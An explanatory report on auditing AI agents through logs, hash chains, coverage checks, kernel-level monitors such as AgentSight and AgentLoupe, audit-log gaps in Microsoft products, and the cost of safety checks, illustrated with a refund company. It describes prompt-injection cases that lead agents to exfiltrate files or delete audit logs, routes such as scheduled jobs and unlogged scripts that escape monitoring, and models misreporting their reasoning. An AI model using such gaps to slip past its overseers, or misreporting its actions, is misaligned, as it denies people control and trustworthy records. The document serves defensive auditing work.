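Entries can also be cut from the end of a chain without making it invalid. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain ending in 263, and only the outside copy of 872 reveals the loss. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that replaying a hash chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if there is an outside copy to check against. Entries logged since the last copy can still be rewritten.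 If the company sends out a digest once an hour during an eight-hour day and logs one entry per call, up to 10,000 entries are exposed at any time.

Signatures help identify who wrote a log, but they don't reveal changes if the company holds the signing key and can sign the altered log again. *Auditable Agents* describes signatures as allowing verification without relying on the original system, which seems too generous in that case. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point that an auditor using an append-only log still has to trust the operator if the operator runs the log. Signing an old log also doesn't show whether it was changed before it was signed.

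Chaining can't reveal an event that was never logged. If an agent makes a fourth refund of 500 euros and the harness doesn't record it, all three digests and the auditor's copy still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a chained log with digests on a public blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. A chain also preserves any false entries in the log. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

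### Why a list of tool calls is not enough

Suppose the owner of the oven writes in her first message that her old card was stolen and the refund must go to a new one. The case runs for days and the model's context fills up. The harness then compacts the context by replacing older messages with a summary, which leaves out the sentence about the card. The agent refunds 640 euros to the old card. In a list of tool calls, the refund looks normal because the amount and the order are correct. To find the error, the auditor needs to know what the summary kept and what it left out.

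Shah and Kathrotia call compaction a state transfer, meaning that the harness moves information from one place to another. They distinguish four places: the model's working context, the session history, the memory that persists between runs, and the environment the agent acts in. A transfer can let in unchecked material, lose something in rewriting, or restore only part of an earlier state. The table applies their proposals to the refund company.

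| Event | What can go wrong | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The payment service is slow to reply, and the agent pays twice under one approval | The approval's identifier and scope, and how often the agent has used it |
| Delegation | A second agent receives the task with permission to pay more than it should | The task, the sources of its inputs, the permissions passed on and the result |
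| Compaction | The summary drops a customer's instruction | Instructions kept and dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript |
| Writing or merging memories | A customer's claim about refund policy later passes for the policy itself | Who supplied each statement, how far to trust it and which older entries it replaces |
| Rollback | Part of an abandoned attempt survives | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and server session, and any effects that already happened |

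Other studies that Shah and Kathrotia cite suggest that these failures are common enough to matter. In one test, compaction methods kept on average only 17 percent of users' constraints. In another, merging memories removed restrictions on how agents could use a claim in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. *Auditable Agents* describes a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, that found an add-on instructing the agent to edit a memory file that influences its later behaviour. A malicious add-on could affect future cases in the same way, and a list of the tool calls in those cases would not show the source of the influence.

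Rollback is harder to audit because some of the relevant information is not text. To save time, the server running the model keeps a KV cache of intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. If the harness abandons an attempt and removes its messages, those calculations may remain in the cache. In 25 of 63 cases in a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the leftover calculations changed a decision they should not have affected, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. This can happen only if the server session survives the rollback. Some commercial services do not expose their cache to customers, and for these Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the cache's state as unknown.

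They tested their proposed records in 240 constructed runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a reused approval or a dropped instruction. The table compares the complete records with two simpler ones and with a version that used only fixed rules. The last column gives the share of faulty runs in which the record showed exactly which step caused the fault.

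| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Causal step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of lifecycle events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with checks by a model as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

These results are weaker evidence than they appear because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and also designed the records to expose such faults, which made a high score likely. They acknowledge that the method still needs broader testing with live models in real operations. The effect of removing fields is more informative. Without the links that trace each passage to its source, the share of causal steps identified fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. It fell to 65.0 percent without the approval and cache information, and to 83.3 percent without the comparison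 of text before and after rewriting. For these faults at least, a company with limited storage has the most reason to keep the source links.

### Decisions made before the run

The agent's behaviour also depends on choices people made before the refund case. The accountant may need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had that week and who had approved them. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers the model's whole life cycle, from choosing training data through testing and deployment to handling incidents.

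In one invented example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank must find out which version gave the advice, how staff had configured it and who had authorized its release. In many organizations, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment-tracking software and email threads. The proposed audit trail brings it together and also records human decisions as separate events. Each approval, waiver of a normal rule or formal statement about the data gets an entry with its owner, reason and scope.

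A waiver can change whether an action complies with policy. If the head of finance suspends the approval rule for one week in December to clear a backlog, a 640-euro refund without approval would comply during that week but violate the policy the day after the suspension ends. The auditor can tell the difference only if the company recorded the waiver and its dates. Zhao and colleagues add that each run's record should identify the model, the tool descriptions and the controls in use, because an auditor needs these identifiers to match the run with the versions in force.

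Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library that adds such entries to a SHA-256 chain. It shows that developers can connect the trail to common tools, but not that auditors reach better conclusions with it. They also warn that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes. If wrong refunds increase the day after a change of instructions, the change may well be the cause, but someone still has to test that.

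### What recorded reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the company can store this text with the tool calls. A well-protected record proves at most that the model produced the text at the recorded time. The text appears to answer the accountant's question about why the kettle refund was 54 euros, but the record can't prove that it describes what led to the payment.

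Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so their harness writes the audit entries itself, in a store that the agent cannot change. Ojewale and colleagues cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations. The closing reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had a related weakness, although those reports were written after the work rather than as reasoning before an action.

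An agent's written reasoning is best treated as an account that an investigator can check. If the agent writes that the refund policy required it to subtract the voucher, the investigator can see whether the policy was in the agent's context and what the policy said. If the agent writes that it approved a claim because the customer mentioned a lawyer, the investigator can rerun similar cases without that mention and count the approvals. Both checks need the original inputs, so the record needs to include them along with the reasoning.

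The absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence than its presence. An agent might respond to the word "lawyer" without mentioning it, so a search for the word in its reasoning would find nothing. The same caution applies when the monitor is a language model. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing the prompt and output of every such check so that an auditor can examine them.

### Recovering responsibility when the log is missing

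Sometimes the text an agent produced survives but the log does not, for example after someone pastes the text into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) presents a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part. As an agent generates text, the method slightly shifts its choice of words according to that agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys then moves a window along the text, scores how well each key fits, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting key changes.

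In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the correct agent. Two language models guessing from the text alone got less than 33 percent right. The hidden signal had no statistically significant effect on accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

Finding out who caused a failure is harder than finding out who wrote a passage. Nian and colleagues studied this problem using transcripts of failed runs in which people had already identified the agent responsible. They applied three existing methods of analysis, each with and without the hidden signals. The table gives the range of results across the three methods.

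| Condition of the transcript | Responsible agent identified without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.2–54.3% | 33.1–54.2% |
| Agents' names removed | 0–4.2% | 21.5–24.5% |
| Boundaries between messages corrupted | 24.5–33.5% | 35.3–37.0% |

The signals clearly help when the names are gone, but the auditor would still blame the wrong agent, or none, in more than three quarters of cases. Finding the decisive step is harder still, and succeeded in only 4.5 to 14.7 percent of cases after the names were removed. One method did better on corrupted transcripts with signals (37.0 percent) than on complete ones (33.1 percent), which suggests that the figures are imprecise and that small differences deserve little weight.

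The method must be in place before the log goes missing, and every agent must use its key. Extensive rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge it. The method also identifies which agent wrote a text, not which agent took an action. It might show which agent wrote the email to the oven's owner, but a payment contains little more than an amount and a card number, which is probably too little text to carry a signal.

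*Auditable Agents* uses these experiments to argue that some accountability can survive the loss of a log. The evidence and the other tools that the paper tests come from the same research group, and the paper does not report a complete audit of one working system. It also acknowledges that no later analysis can restore a required field that left no trace anywhere. The company might work out which agent wrote to the oven's owner but not whether anyone approved the 640 euros.

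## How can anyone know that the record leaves nothing out?

The 640-euro refund for the oven at least left an entry that an auditor could question. A refund that the tool never captured leaves nothing to question. The measure of completeness is a fraction, which engineers often call coverage:

coverage = relevant actions in the record / all relevant actions

The refund company can count the actions in its record, but not the total number its agents took. Suppose the record lists 80,000 tool calls for a day. Coverage is 100 percent if the agents made 80,000 calls and 80 percent if they made 100,000, and the record looks the same either way.

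Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any record outside its operator's control, no sound method can conclude from the records that the agent obeyed the rules. This is because for every history in which the agent obeyed, there is another with identical records in which it did not. The result holds even for a signed and hash-chained log. The proof assumes that independent records are accurate and that the operator can't alter them.

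Proving a record incomplete is much easier, since one payment in the bank's records that is missing from the company's is enough. If the record holds r actions and k more are found in another source, coverage is at most r / (r + k). With 80,000 calls recorded and another 400 found elsewhere, coverage is at most about 99.5 percent. Further searching could lower that figure, unless the other source is known to be complete.

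### Ways to obtain an independent count

The most direct way is to observe the same actions from a second place and compare the lists. Suppose the harness logs 900 file accesses in an hour, a sensor in the operating system logs 950, and 880 appear in both. Together they show 970 different accesses. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two overlapping samples with the formula

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap

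which here gives 900 × 950 / 880, or about 972. Only about two accesses would have escaped both lists. But the formula assumes that missing an action in one place makes it no more likely to be missing in the other, and agents often break this assumption. Toyoda and colleagues found five paths that escape both the harness and a gateway, and actions on those paths would never enter the calculation.

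Sequence numbers reveal losses within a single log. If the harness numbers its calls and the record jumps from 1,041 to 1,043, one entry is missing. The numbers have to be consecutive, because numbers that merely increase can leave gaps even when nothing is lost. They also have to be assigned before records can be lost, for example by a busy server dropping them. If a script contacts the payment service without going through the harness, the call gets no number and leaves no gap in the record.

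The harness could also mark the start and end of each phase of work, such as a refund case, and give the number of calls made in the closing marker. If the closing marker for the kettle case gives 20 and the record holds 19, a call is missing. If there is no closing marker, the agent crashed, is still working or lost its connection to the log. The harness should also write "approval not required" for a 54-euro refund, because a blank could mean that someone skipped the step. GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* (2025) describes a simple commercial version of these markers, an audit event that shows which agent sessions have started, finished or failed. These markers don't reveal a session that never reports its start.

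The service that receives an action can also issue a signed receipt for it. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes such receipts, warns that verifying each receipt in a set doesn't show whether the set is complete. The log that stores the receipts may leave some out, or the agent's owner may search one log when the receipts are in another. One remedy in the paper is to send every receipt to several independent logs and search them all. A dishonest log could then hide a receipt only if every other log that received it also hid it.

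### Reconciling one day of refunds

The payment provider keeps its own log for its own purposes, so it is a good second source for refunds. Suppose the company's record shows 3,200 refunds by agents in one day and the provider's log shows 3,205. The totals differ by only five, but thirteen refunds are unmatched, with nine appearing only in the provider's log and four only in the company's record. The company finds them by matching every entry on the refund's identifier, amount and card.

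| Where the refund appears | Number | What the company finds |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs | 3,196 | Identifier, amount and card agree |
| Company's record only | 3 | The agent requested them just before midnight and the provider paid them on Wednesday |
| Company's record only | 1 | The harness logged a success, but the provider paid nothing |
| Provider's log only | 2 | The company's record has them under Monday evening |
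| Provider's log only | 3 | An employee paid them by hand on the provider's website |
| Provider's log only | 3 | The harness tried again after a slow reply, and the customers received their money twice |
| Provider's log only | 1 | A job that an agent had scheduled on Monday sent the payment |

Excluding the employee's three refunds, the provider's log contained 3,202 payments caused by the agents. The company had recorded 3,198 of them, including the two from Monday evening, so coverage was 3,198 / 3,202, or about 99.9 percent. The four missing refunds matter despite the high coverage, because three are double payments and the fourth was made through a route that nobody was monitoring.

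The company's record and the provider's log have to be checked against each other in both directions. Looking up the company's entries in the provider's log tests whether the recorded payments really happened, which auditors call occurrence. This check exposes the case of the customer who was told her money was coming but never got it. Looking up the provider's entries in the company's record tests completeness, or whether the record leaves any payments out. Zhao and colleagues note that auditors have long tested completeness by tracing confirmations from third parties into a firm's books. An agent's log usually has no independent record to check it against until someone arranges one.

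Another difficulty, as with the employee's refunds, is that an action missing from an agent's log may not be the agent's. In a case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, a mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's validly signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route outside its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Finding out which happened requires another record of where the email came from, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program. The refund company can avoid the problem by giving the agents payment credentials that no employee uses.

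Refunds make up only about 4 percent of the day's 80,000 calls. The company could check emails against the mail server's log and database queries against the database's own log, but a script that reads a local file involves no outside service. The company should therefore report coverage separately for each kind of action, because an overall figure would mix well-checked payments with file accesses that have no second count.

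### What each position misses

Each of the four places where a company can install a tool has its own blind spots. The table lists these blind spots, each with a record that could reveal what the tool missed.

| Position | What it misses | Where the omission might show up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's framework | What a script does once it has started, jobs that run later, agents built on other frameworks | Operating-system events, receiving service's log |
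| Gateway | Tools that run locally, connections that go around it | Network log, receiving service's log |
| Operating system and network boundary | The reason for an action, anything on a machine without the sensor | Framework's log, receiving service's log |
| Receiving service | Actions that never reach it, the reason for those that do | Framework's log, operating-system events |

The refund from the scheduled job would test most of these positions. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a malicious case with the same structure, in which an agent schedules a script that connects to an attacker's machine an hour later. LangSmith and Langfuse, which record events inside the framework, can show the conversation and the creation of the job, but not its later run. Falco, which monitors system events, shows the run and the connection, but not the conversation that explains them.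 More elaborate system-level tools can trace the script back to the agent's process, but they treat a whole session as one source, so an auditor can't tell which of the model's responses led to the job.

### How AgentSight links requests to system events

Zheng and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for this separation between what a model asks for and what the computer does. Their tool, AgentSight, collects both kinds of information from outside the agent and joins them.

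Text exchanged between the agent and the model is normally encrypted as it crosses the network. AgentSight reads this text using eBPF, a Linux facility that lets administrators attach small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and to functions in other software. AgentSight attaches some of these programs to the functions that the agent's encryption library uses to send and receive data, so it can copy a request just before encryption and a response just after decryption without changing the agent.

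Other probes report when a process starts another process, runs a program, opens a file or makes a connection. In the kettle case, the voucher script runs as a child process of the harness and may start child processes of its own. AgentSight tracks which process started which, and discards events from unrelated programs before they leave the kernel.

It then looks for three signs that a response from the model caused an event:

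- **Lineage:** the event comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Timing:** the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

Suppose the model outputs a request to run `voucher.py`, and 200 milliseconds later a child of the harness opens a file of that name. All three signs agree, and the request almost certainly caused the event. But if two responses arrive close together and both lead to scripts that open the same price list, the signs don't show which response caused which access. Zheng and colleagues write that the signs together "definitively establish" causation, which is too strong because the method infers links from coincidences.

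A second language model reads the joined trace asynchronously and reports anything suspicious. In one trial, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to read a system file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model correctly identified the sequence as an attack. In other trials, AgentSight exposed an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that delayed each other by locking files. These trials show that the joined trace can be useful, but Zheng and colleagues had no independent list of the agents' actions to compare it with, so they couldn't tell what share AgentSight captured.

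In a test of how much AgentSight slows an agent down, Claude Code performed each of three tasks three times with the tool and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper claims an overhead of less than 3 percent, which holds for the average, 2.9 percent, but not for the first two tasks. The largest percentage overhead amounts to only 1.1 seconds. A model's response time can easily vary by that much, and three runs are too few to separate the tool's effect from this variation. The results suggest that the overhead is small, but they don't support a guarantee of less than 3 percent.

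### What AgentLoupe changes

AgentSight would probably fail to explain the refund from the scheduled job. The operating system's scheduler started the job, so the job isn't a descendant of the agent, and it ran many hours after the 500-millisecond window closed. AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented in autumn 2026, addresses this by labeling each interaction with the model and passing the label on to whatever the agent touches.

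In the refund case, the model's response on Monday and the agent's process would both carry label 57. When the process writes the script, AgentLoupe records the label for the file. On Tuesday the scheduler opens the file and runs it, and the new process inherits the label. When that process connects to the payment service, the label passes to the connection. The auditor can then follow label 57 from the payment back to Monday's conversation, however much time has passed.

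Labels could spread too widely to be useful. If every process that reads a shared file takes on that file's label and passes it to every file it then writes, much of the activity on the computer may soon appear to be the work of one refund agent. AgentLoupe limits the spread by passing labels only at defined points, such as opening a file or starting a process. It also starts a new label for each independent prompt, with a pointer to the old one if there was a connection.

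Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on the scheduled attack and on a case in which one session planted an instruction that a later session followed. AgentLoupe traced both to their origin. They argue that AgentSight could not have done so, which follows from its design, but they don't report running AgentSight on the two cases. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones.

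The labels cost time. Bao and colleagues ran three similar tasks five times each and measured both tools against an agent without either.

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average overhead is again 2.9 percent, but its results for individual tasks differ considerably from those of Zheng and colleagues, who used different computers, models and repositories. Compilation was 0.1 percent faster with AgentLoupe running and its labels switched off than with no tool. That difference must be chance, and it gives an idea of how imprecise such figures are. The extra time that labels add to compilation is more believable, because compilation opens many files and each one needs a check.

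AgentLoupe also marks a record when it has cut the text short or lost part of it. Without the mark, an auditor might think that the record of the conversation behind a payment was complete.

### What lies beyond the boundary

Zheng and colleagues write that monitoring the kernel leaves no system action unobserved. This can be true only on the machine where the monitor runs, and only for the events its probes cover. Both tools also depend on finding the right functions in the encryption library. If an agent encrypts its traffic with a library they don't probe, they can still see the agent's files and connections, but not its conversation with the model.

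A company's sensors can't record what happens inside another company's cloud. Suppose the refund agent asks a delivery firm's agent whether the kettle was damaged in transit. The refund company's sensor can capture the question and the reply, but not which files the other agent read, whether it consulted a person or what else it did with the customer's name. The same is true when a model provider runs a search or code on its own servers as part of a response.

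*Auditable Agents* treats this as normal in systems that span several vendors, where each vendor may hold only part of the trace. The refund company can require the delivery firm to supply its logs, but the firm would be recording its own agent's conduct, so the company would again need a second source to check those logs. It may find one for particular actions, such as a parcel scan in a third firm's system. For other actions, the company should state that its figures cover only its own machines.

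Before it can do that, the company has to know which agents it has. If an employee connects an unapproved agent to the refund system, that agent's actions add to the total that the record should cover, but no sensor on the approved agents' servers will capture them. Invoices from model providers offer a rough check, since a bill for more model calls than the record contains means that something else is using the account. This check would miss an agent running on the employee's private account.

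### GitLab's dashboard

GitLab, which hosts and manages software projects, has a test version of a product meant to solve this problem, called the AI Governance Dashboard. It brings together GitLab's own agents and outside ones that run on developers' computers, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. GitLab advertises a single audit trail that records every agent action.

How much the dashboard receives depends on its configuration. The standard setup command installs hooks, small scripts that report what Claude Code does. Cursor and Codex need an additional option, which creates a background job that sends their sessions every 30 minutes. A session that starts just after a transfer can stay off the dashboard for half an hour. If the refund company's agents reported this way, and their 80,000 calls were spread evenly over 24 hours, up to about 1,670 calls would be waiting to be sent at any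 moment. An auditor who counts before a transfer will find actions missing that are only delayed, but if a computer fails before the transfer, it may never send its records.

According to GitLab's documentation, *Audit AI events*, storage of these events is off by default. A customer that runs its own gateway for GitLab's agents has to configure it to forward events, or none will appear. For some automated processes, GitLab keeps only metadata, such as the time, model and tool names, without the prompts or responses.

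An empty dashboard can mean that no agents ran or that nobody switched on recording. According to its documentation, Microsoft logs the use of other companies' AI applications only if the customer has enabled a separately billed feature. GitLab provides a command that checks whether the setup on a computer works, but the customer still needs a list of computers to run it on.

### The missing file names in Microsoft 365 Copilot

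Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read a company's files to answer an employee's question. Its audit log should list every file it used. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing it. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he writes that he found the fault by accident, so ordinary users could have triggered it without meaning to.

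Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman describes the audit log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Copilot produced an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says more specifically that the entry for the interaction lacked the file's name. If so, the log showed that the employee had used Copilot, but not what Copilot had read.

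*Auditable Agents* has a separate measure for each of these two failures. Action coverage is the share of actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the share of necessary details that the record keeps for each of those actions. Counting Copilot's entries would not have revealed the fault, because it could occur without any entry being missing. Someone would have had to compare the files named in the log with the files Copilot actually read. There was no obvious separate list of the files read, because, as Korman notes, Microsoft by design logs such access as a Copilot interaction and not as the user opening the file.

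Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it "important", one level below "critical". He says that Copilot's behaviour had begun to change by 10 July and that Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft changed the service centrally, so customers had nothing to install. Office 365 for IT Pros then repeated the kind of request that had caused the fault and found the details of the files in the audit record. This is a single test, but neither Korman nor Microsoft ran it.

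Customers could not learn from the repair which older entries were incomplete. Michael Bargury, another security researcher, had described the fault at a conference in August 2024, so it may have affected logs for a year. Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. A company investigating a leak from that period might therefore take a file's absence from the log as evidence that Copilot hadn't read it.

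### Testing with known actions

A customer can look for such faults by performing an action and checking whether it appears in the log, which doesn't require knowing how the product works inside. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers created an agent, shared it, published it and changed its settings. They then waited 24 hours for delayed entries and compared the log with the events that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged.

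Microsoft's logs omitted four kinds of event, including changes to who could use an agent without signing in and changes to the logging of its conversations. Someone could therefore have opened an agent to outsiders and switched off part of its record without either change being logged. Microsoft fixed the logging, and in October 2025 Datadog found that all four kinds of event appeared.

This method supplies a known denominator, because the tester knows exactly which actions took place. It cannot show for certain whether the record includes actions that nobody thought to test, and the number of test actions a company needs is a statistical question. The result can also become outdated. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two of the four kinds of event were missing again. They appeared only intermittently in later tests, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could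 not reproduce the problem. The refund company would therefore need to repeat its test refunds after each update to the harness, the payment software or the logging tool, and at intervals in between, because a supplier can change a cloud service without announcing it.

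## How much does recording and checking slow agents down?

Checking a tool call against fixed rules adds very little delay. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured the delay added by their gateway, which pauses each tool call until the check is complete. The gateway compares all the text in the call's arguments with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a database command hidden in a search term. It then applies the company's own rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

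| Delay over 1,000 calls | Per call | If all 20 calls in a refund case took this long | Share of 20 one-second model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8.3 ms | 166 ms | 0.8% |
| p95 | 14.7 ms | 294 ms | 1.5% |
| p99 | 23.1 ms | 462 ms | 2.3% |

Yuan and colleagues put a typical model call at 1 to 30 seconds, so the model takes between 20 seconds and ten minutes over a 20-call case. No customer would notice another 166 milliseconds. A 20-call case has a 64 percent chance of including at least one delay above the p95 figure (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the delays are independent), but even if every call had the p99 delay, the case would take less than half a second longer.

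The three figures are less exact than they look, since a histogram in the same paper gives them as 8.1, 16.1 and 20.8 milliseconds. More importantly, the gateway ran locally and received the calls one after another. If the refund company put the gateway in a distant data centre with a round trip of 30 milliseconds, each case would take another 600 milliseconds. The test also didn't cover many agents calling at once, although the company's 80,000 calls a day average only 2.8 a second.

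Most of the delay probably comes from sending the call to the gateway and back. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway built into an operating system, reports 7.5 microseconds for its text filter and 0.73 microseconds for adding an entry to a hash-chained log. A microsecond is a thousandth of a millisecond. Adding log entries for all 80,000 calls would take about 0.06 seconds a day at that speed.

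False alarms can delay agents far more than the check itself. Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database searches with an "or" in their conditions. At the same rate, the refund company would have 960 false alarms a day. If a person took two minutes to release each one, the average delay over all calls would be 0.012 × 120 = 1.44 seconds, more than 170 times the median delay of the check. Even an instant approval adds about a second, because the waiting agent's software checks for a decision only every two seconds. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools. A company comparing gateways should measure false alarms on its own calls as well as the delay of the check.

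Tools can also save time by reusing earlier verdicts. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a check that returns a stored verdict in under 5 milliseconds if it has already examined the same tool with the same arguments, and runs in full otherwise. This suits repeated searches better than payments. When the harness paid three customers twice, each second request may well have had the same arguments as the first, in which case a stored "allow" would have let it through unless something else counted repeats.

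### What is worth waiting for?

Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback makes the agent request a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. By the time an asynchronous check ran, the damage would be done and part of the evidence gone, whereas a synchronous check can stop the command if it detects the danger.

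Suppose a check needs a language model, for example to judge whether a photograph shows a broken kettle, and takes five seconds.

| Action in the kettle case | If the agent waits | If the agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | Five seconds lost, usually for nothing | Little to undo, unless the agent had no right to the data |
| Paying 54 euros | The company can stop a wrong payment | The money leaves after two seconds, but the company can stop the next payment |
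| Emailing the customer | The company can stop a wrong message | It can only send a correction |
| Correcting the stock count | Five seconds lost | Staff can usually correct the count again |

Waiting at all 20 calls would add 100 seconds to the case. Over an agent's 400 daily calls, the waits would add 33 minutes to an eight-hour day. If the agent waits only at the payment, the case takes five seconds longer.

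An asynchronous check removes most of the waiting, as AgentSight's average overhead of 2.9 percent suggests, but the monitor's computing still costs money. If the monitor uses a model as expensive as the agent's and reads the same text, checking every call roughly doubles the cost of the models.

The company can also start a slow check early. The monitor could begin reading the customer's message and the delivery record while the agent is still working, so that

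added delay = max(0, time the check still needs when the agent requests payment).

If the agent reaches the payment 40 seconds after the monitor starts a five-second check, the check adds no delay. But the monitor can't check an amount the agent hasn't yet requested, so a quick rule would still have to compare the final sum and card with the order. The payment would have to wait for the results of both checks.

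Making an agent wait for a check before a call helps only if software outside the model enforces the verdict. *ElephantBroker* adds verdicts to the agent's instructions, but it also has a separate layer that rejects the call.

### Sampling in Google's Dapper

Engineers had to limit the overhead of tracing long before they applied it to AI agents. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google traced requests through its own systems. One web search could involve thousands of machines and many services built by different teams, so an engineer who saw a slow search often couldn't tell which service was responsible.

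Dapper had to cover nearly every service and run all the time, because unusual behaviour is often impossible to reproduce. Sigelman and colleagues derived three design goals from these requirements: low overhead, no extra work for the programmers of each service, and enough capacity for Google's growth. They also wanted the data to be ready for analysis within about a minute. They saw that high overhead would reduce coverage, because teams might switch tracing off if it slowed their services.

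Each request carried an identifier from machine to machine. The machines wrote a short record of each step, averaging 426 bytes, to a local file. A separate program collected the files later, so the request didn't wait for the collection. The median record reached the central store in under 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time, the slowest 2 percent could take many hours.

Writing the records still slowed the machines down. The table shows how a cluster of web-search servers was affected when Dapper traced different shares of the requests.

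| Requests traced | Change in average latency | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

Throughput is the number of requests the cluster can handle in a given time. Google's experimental error was 2.5 percent for latency and 0.15 percent for throughput, so the effects in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The apparent 0.2 percent speedup in searches is measurement error.

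The first production version of Dapper traced about one request in 1,024. This was enough to study performance in a busy service, because a pattern that matters there occurs thousands of times. If p is the share of requests traced and a pattern occurs n times, then

chance of recording it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that slows 10,000 searches has a more than 99.99 percent chance of appearing in the sample. A single 640-euro refund made without approval has a chance of about 0.1 percent, and the company would need roughly 3,070 such refunds for a 95 percent chance of recording at least one. A small random sample works well for analyzing typical performance, but an auditor checking a particular payment needs the record of that payment.

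Sigelman and colleagues recognised that sampling could miss important events in services with less traffic, and they were introducing a scheme to trace a larger share of requests in those services. They thought a service with dozens of requests a second could trace them all. The refund company makes fewer than three tool calls a second, so by this standard it doesn't need to sample its basic records. Dapper's 16.3 percent is also a poor guide to the delay for agents, because a web search finishes much sooner than most model calls, so the same few milliseconds are a larger share of its time.

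If the company does sample some bulky material, such as full screenshots, it should choose whole cases. Dapper converts a request's identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the entire trace if the number falls below a limit. If the company instead chose each call separately, even keeping half of all calls would leave only about one 20-call case in a million complete.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies watch high-stakes agents more closely than low-stakes ones. A company might, for example, record every refund but few stock searches. Srikumar and Nguyen also mention NetFlow, a protocol for recording network traffic that can log one packet in 1,000. Sampling refunds at that rate would leave out most of the payments that the company has reason to worry about.

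### Two-stage checking

Checking can also take less computation if a compute-heavy model examines only the cases that a simpler method finds suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to 2001 work on recognising objects in images, in which a first test that needed little computation dismissed most of the candidates.

Anthropic uses this method to stop its Claude models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its original classifiers, models trained to recognise such content, required about 23 percent more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares them with three newer systems. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses testers found per million attempts to get past each system.

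| System | What it examines | Computing cost of the safeguard, older system = 100 | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | Requests and answers separately | 100 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Each answer together with its request | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage system | Everything with a small classifier, about 10% with a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Production system | Everything with a probe, about 5.5% with a classifier as well | 3.5 | 5.1 |

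The cost of two-stage checking per exchange is

C = a + e × b

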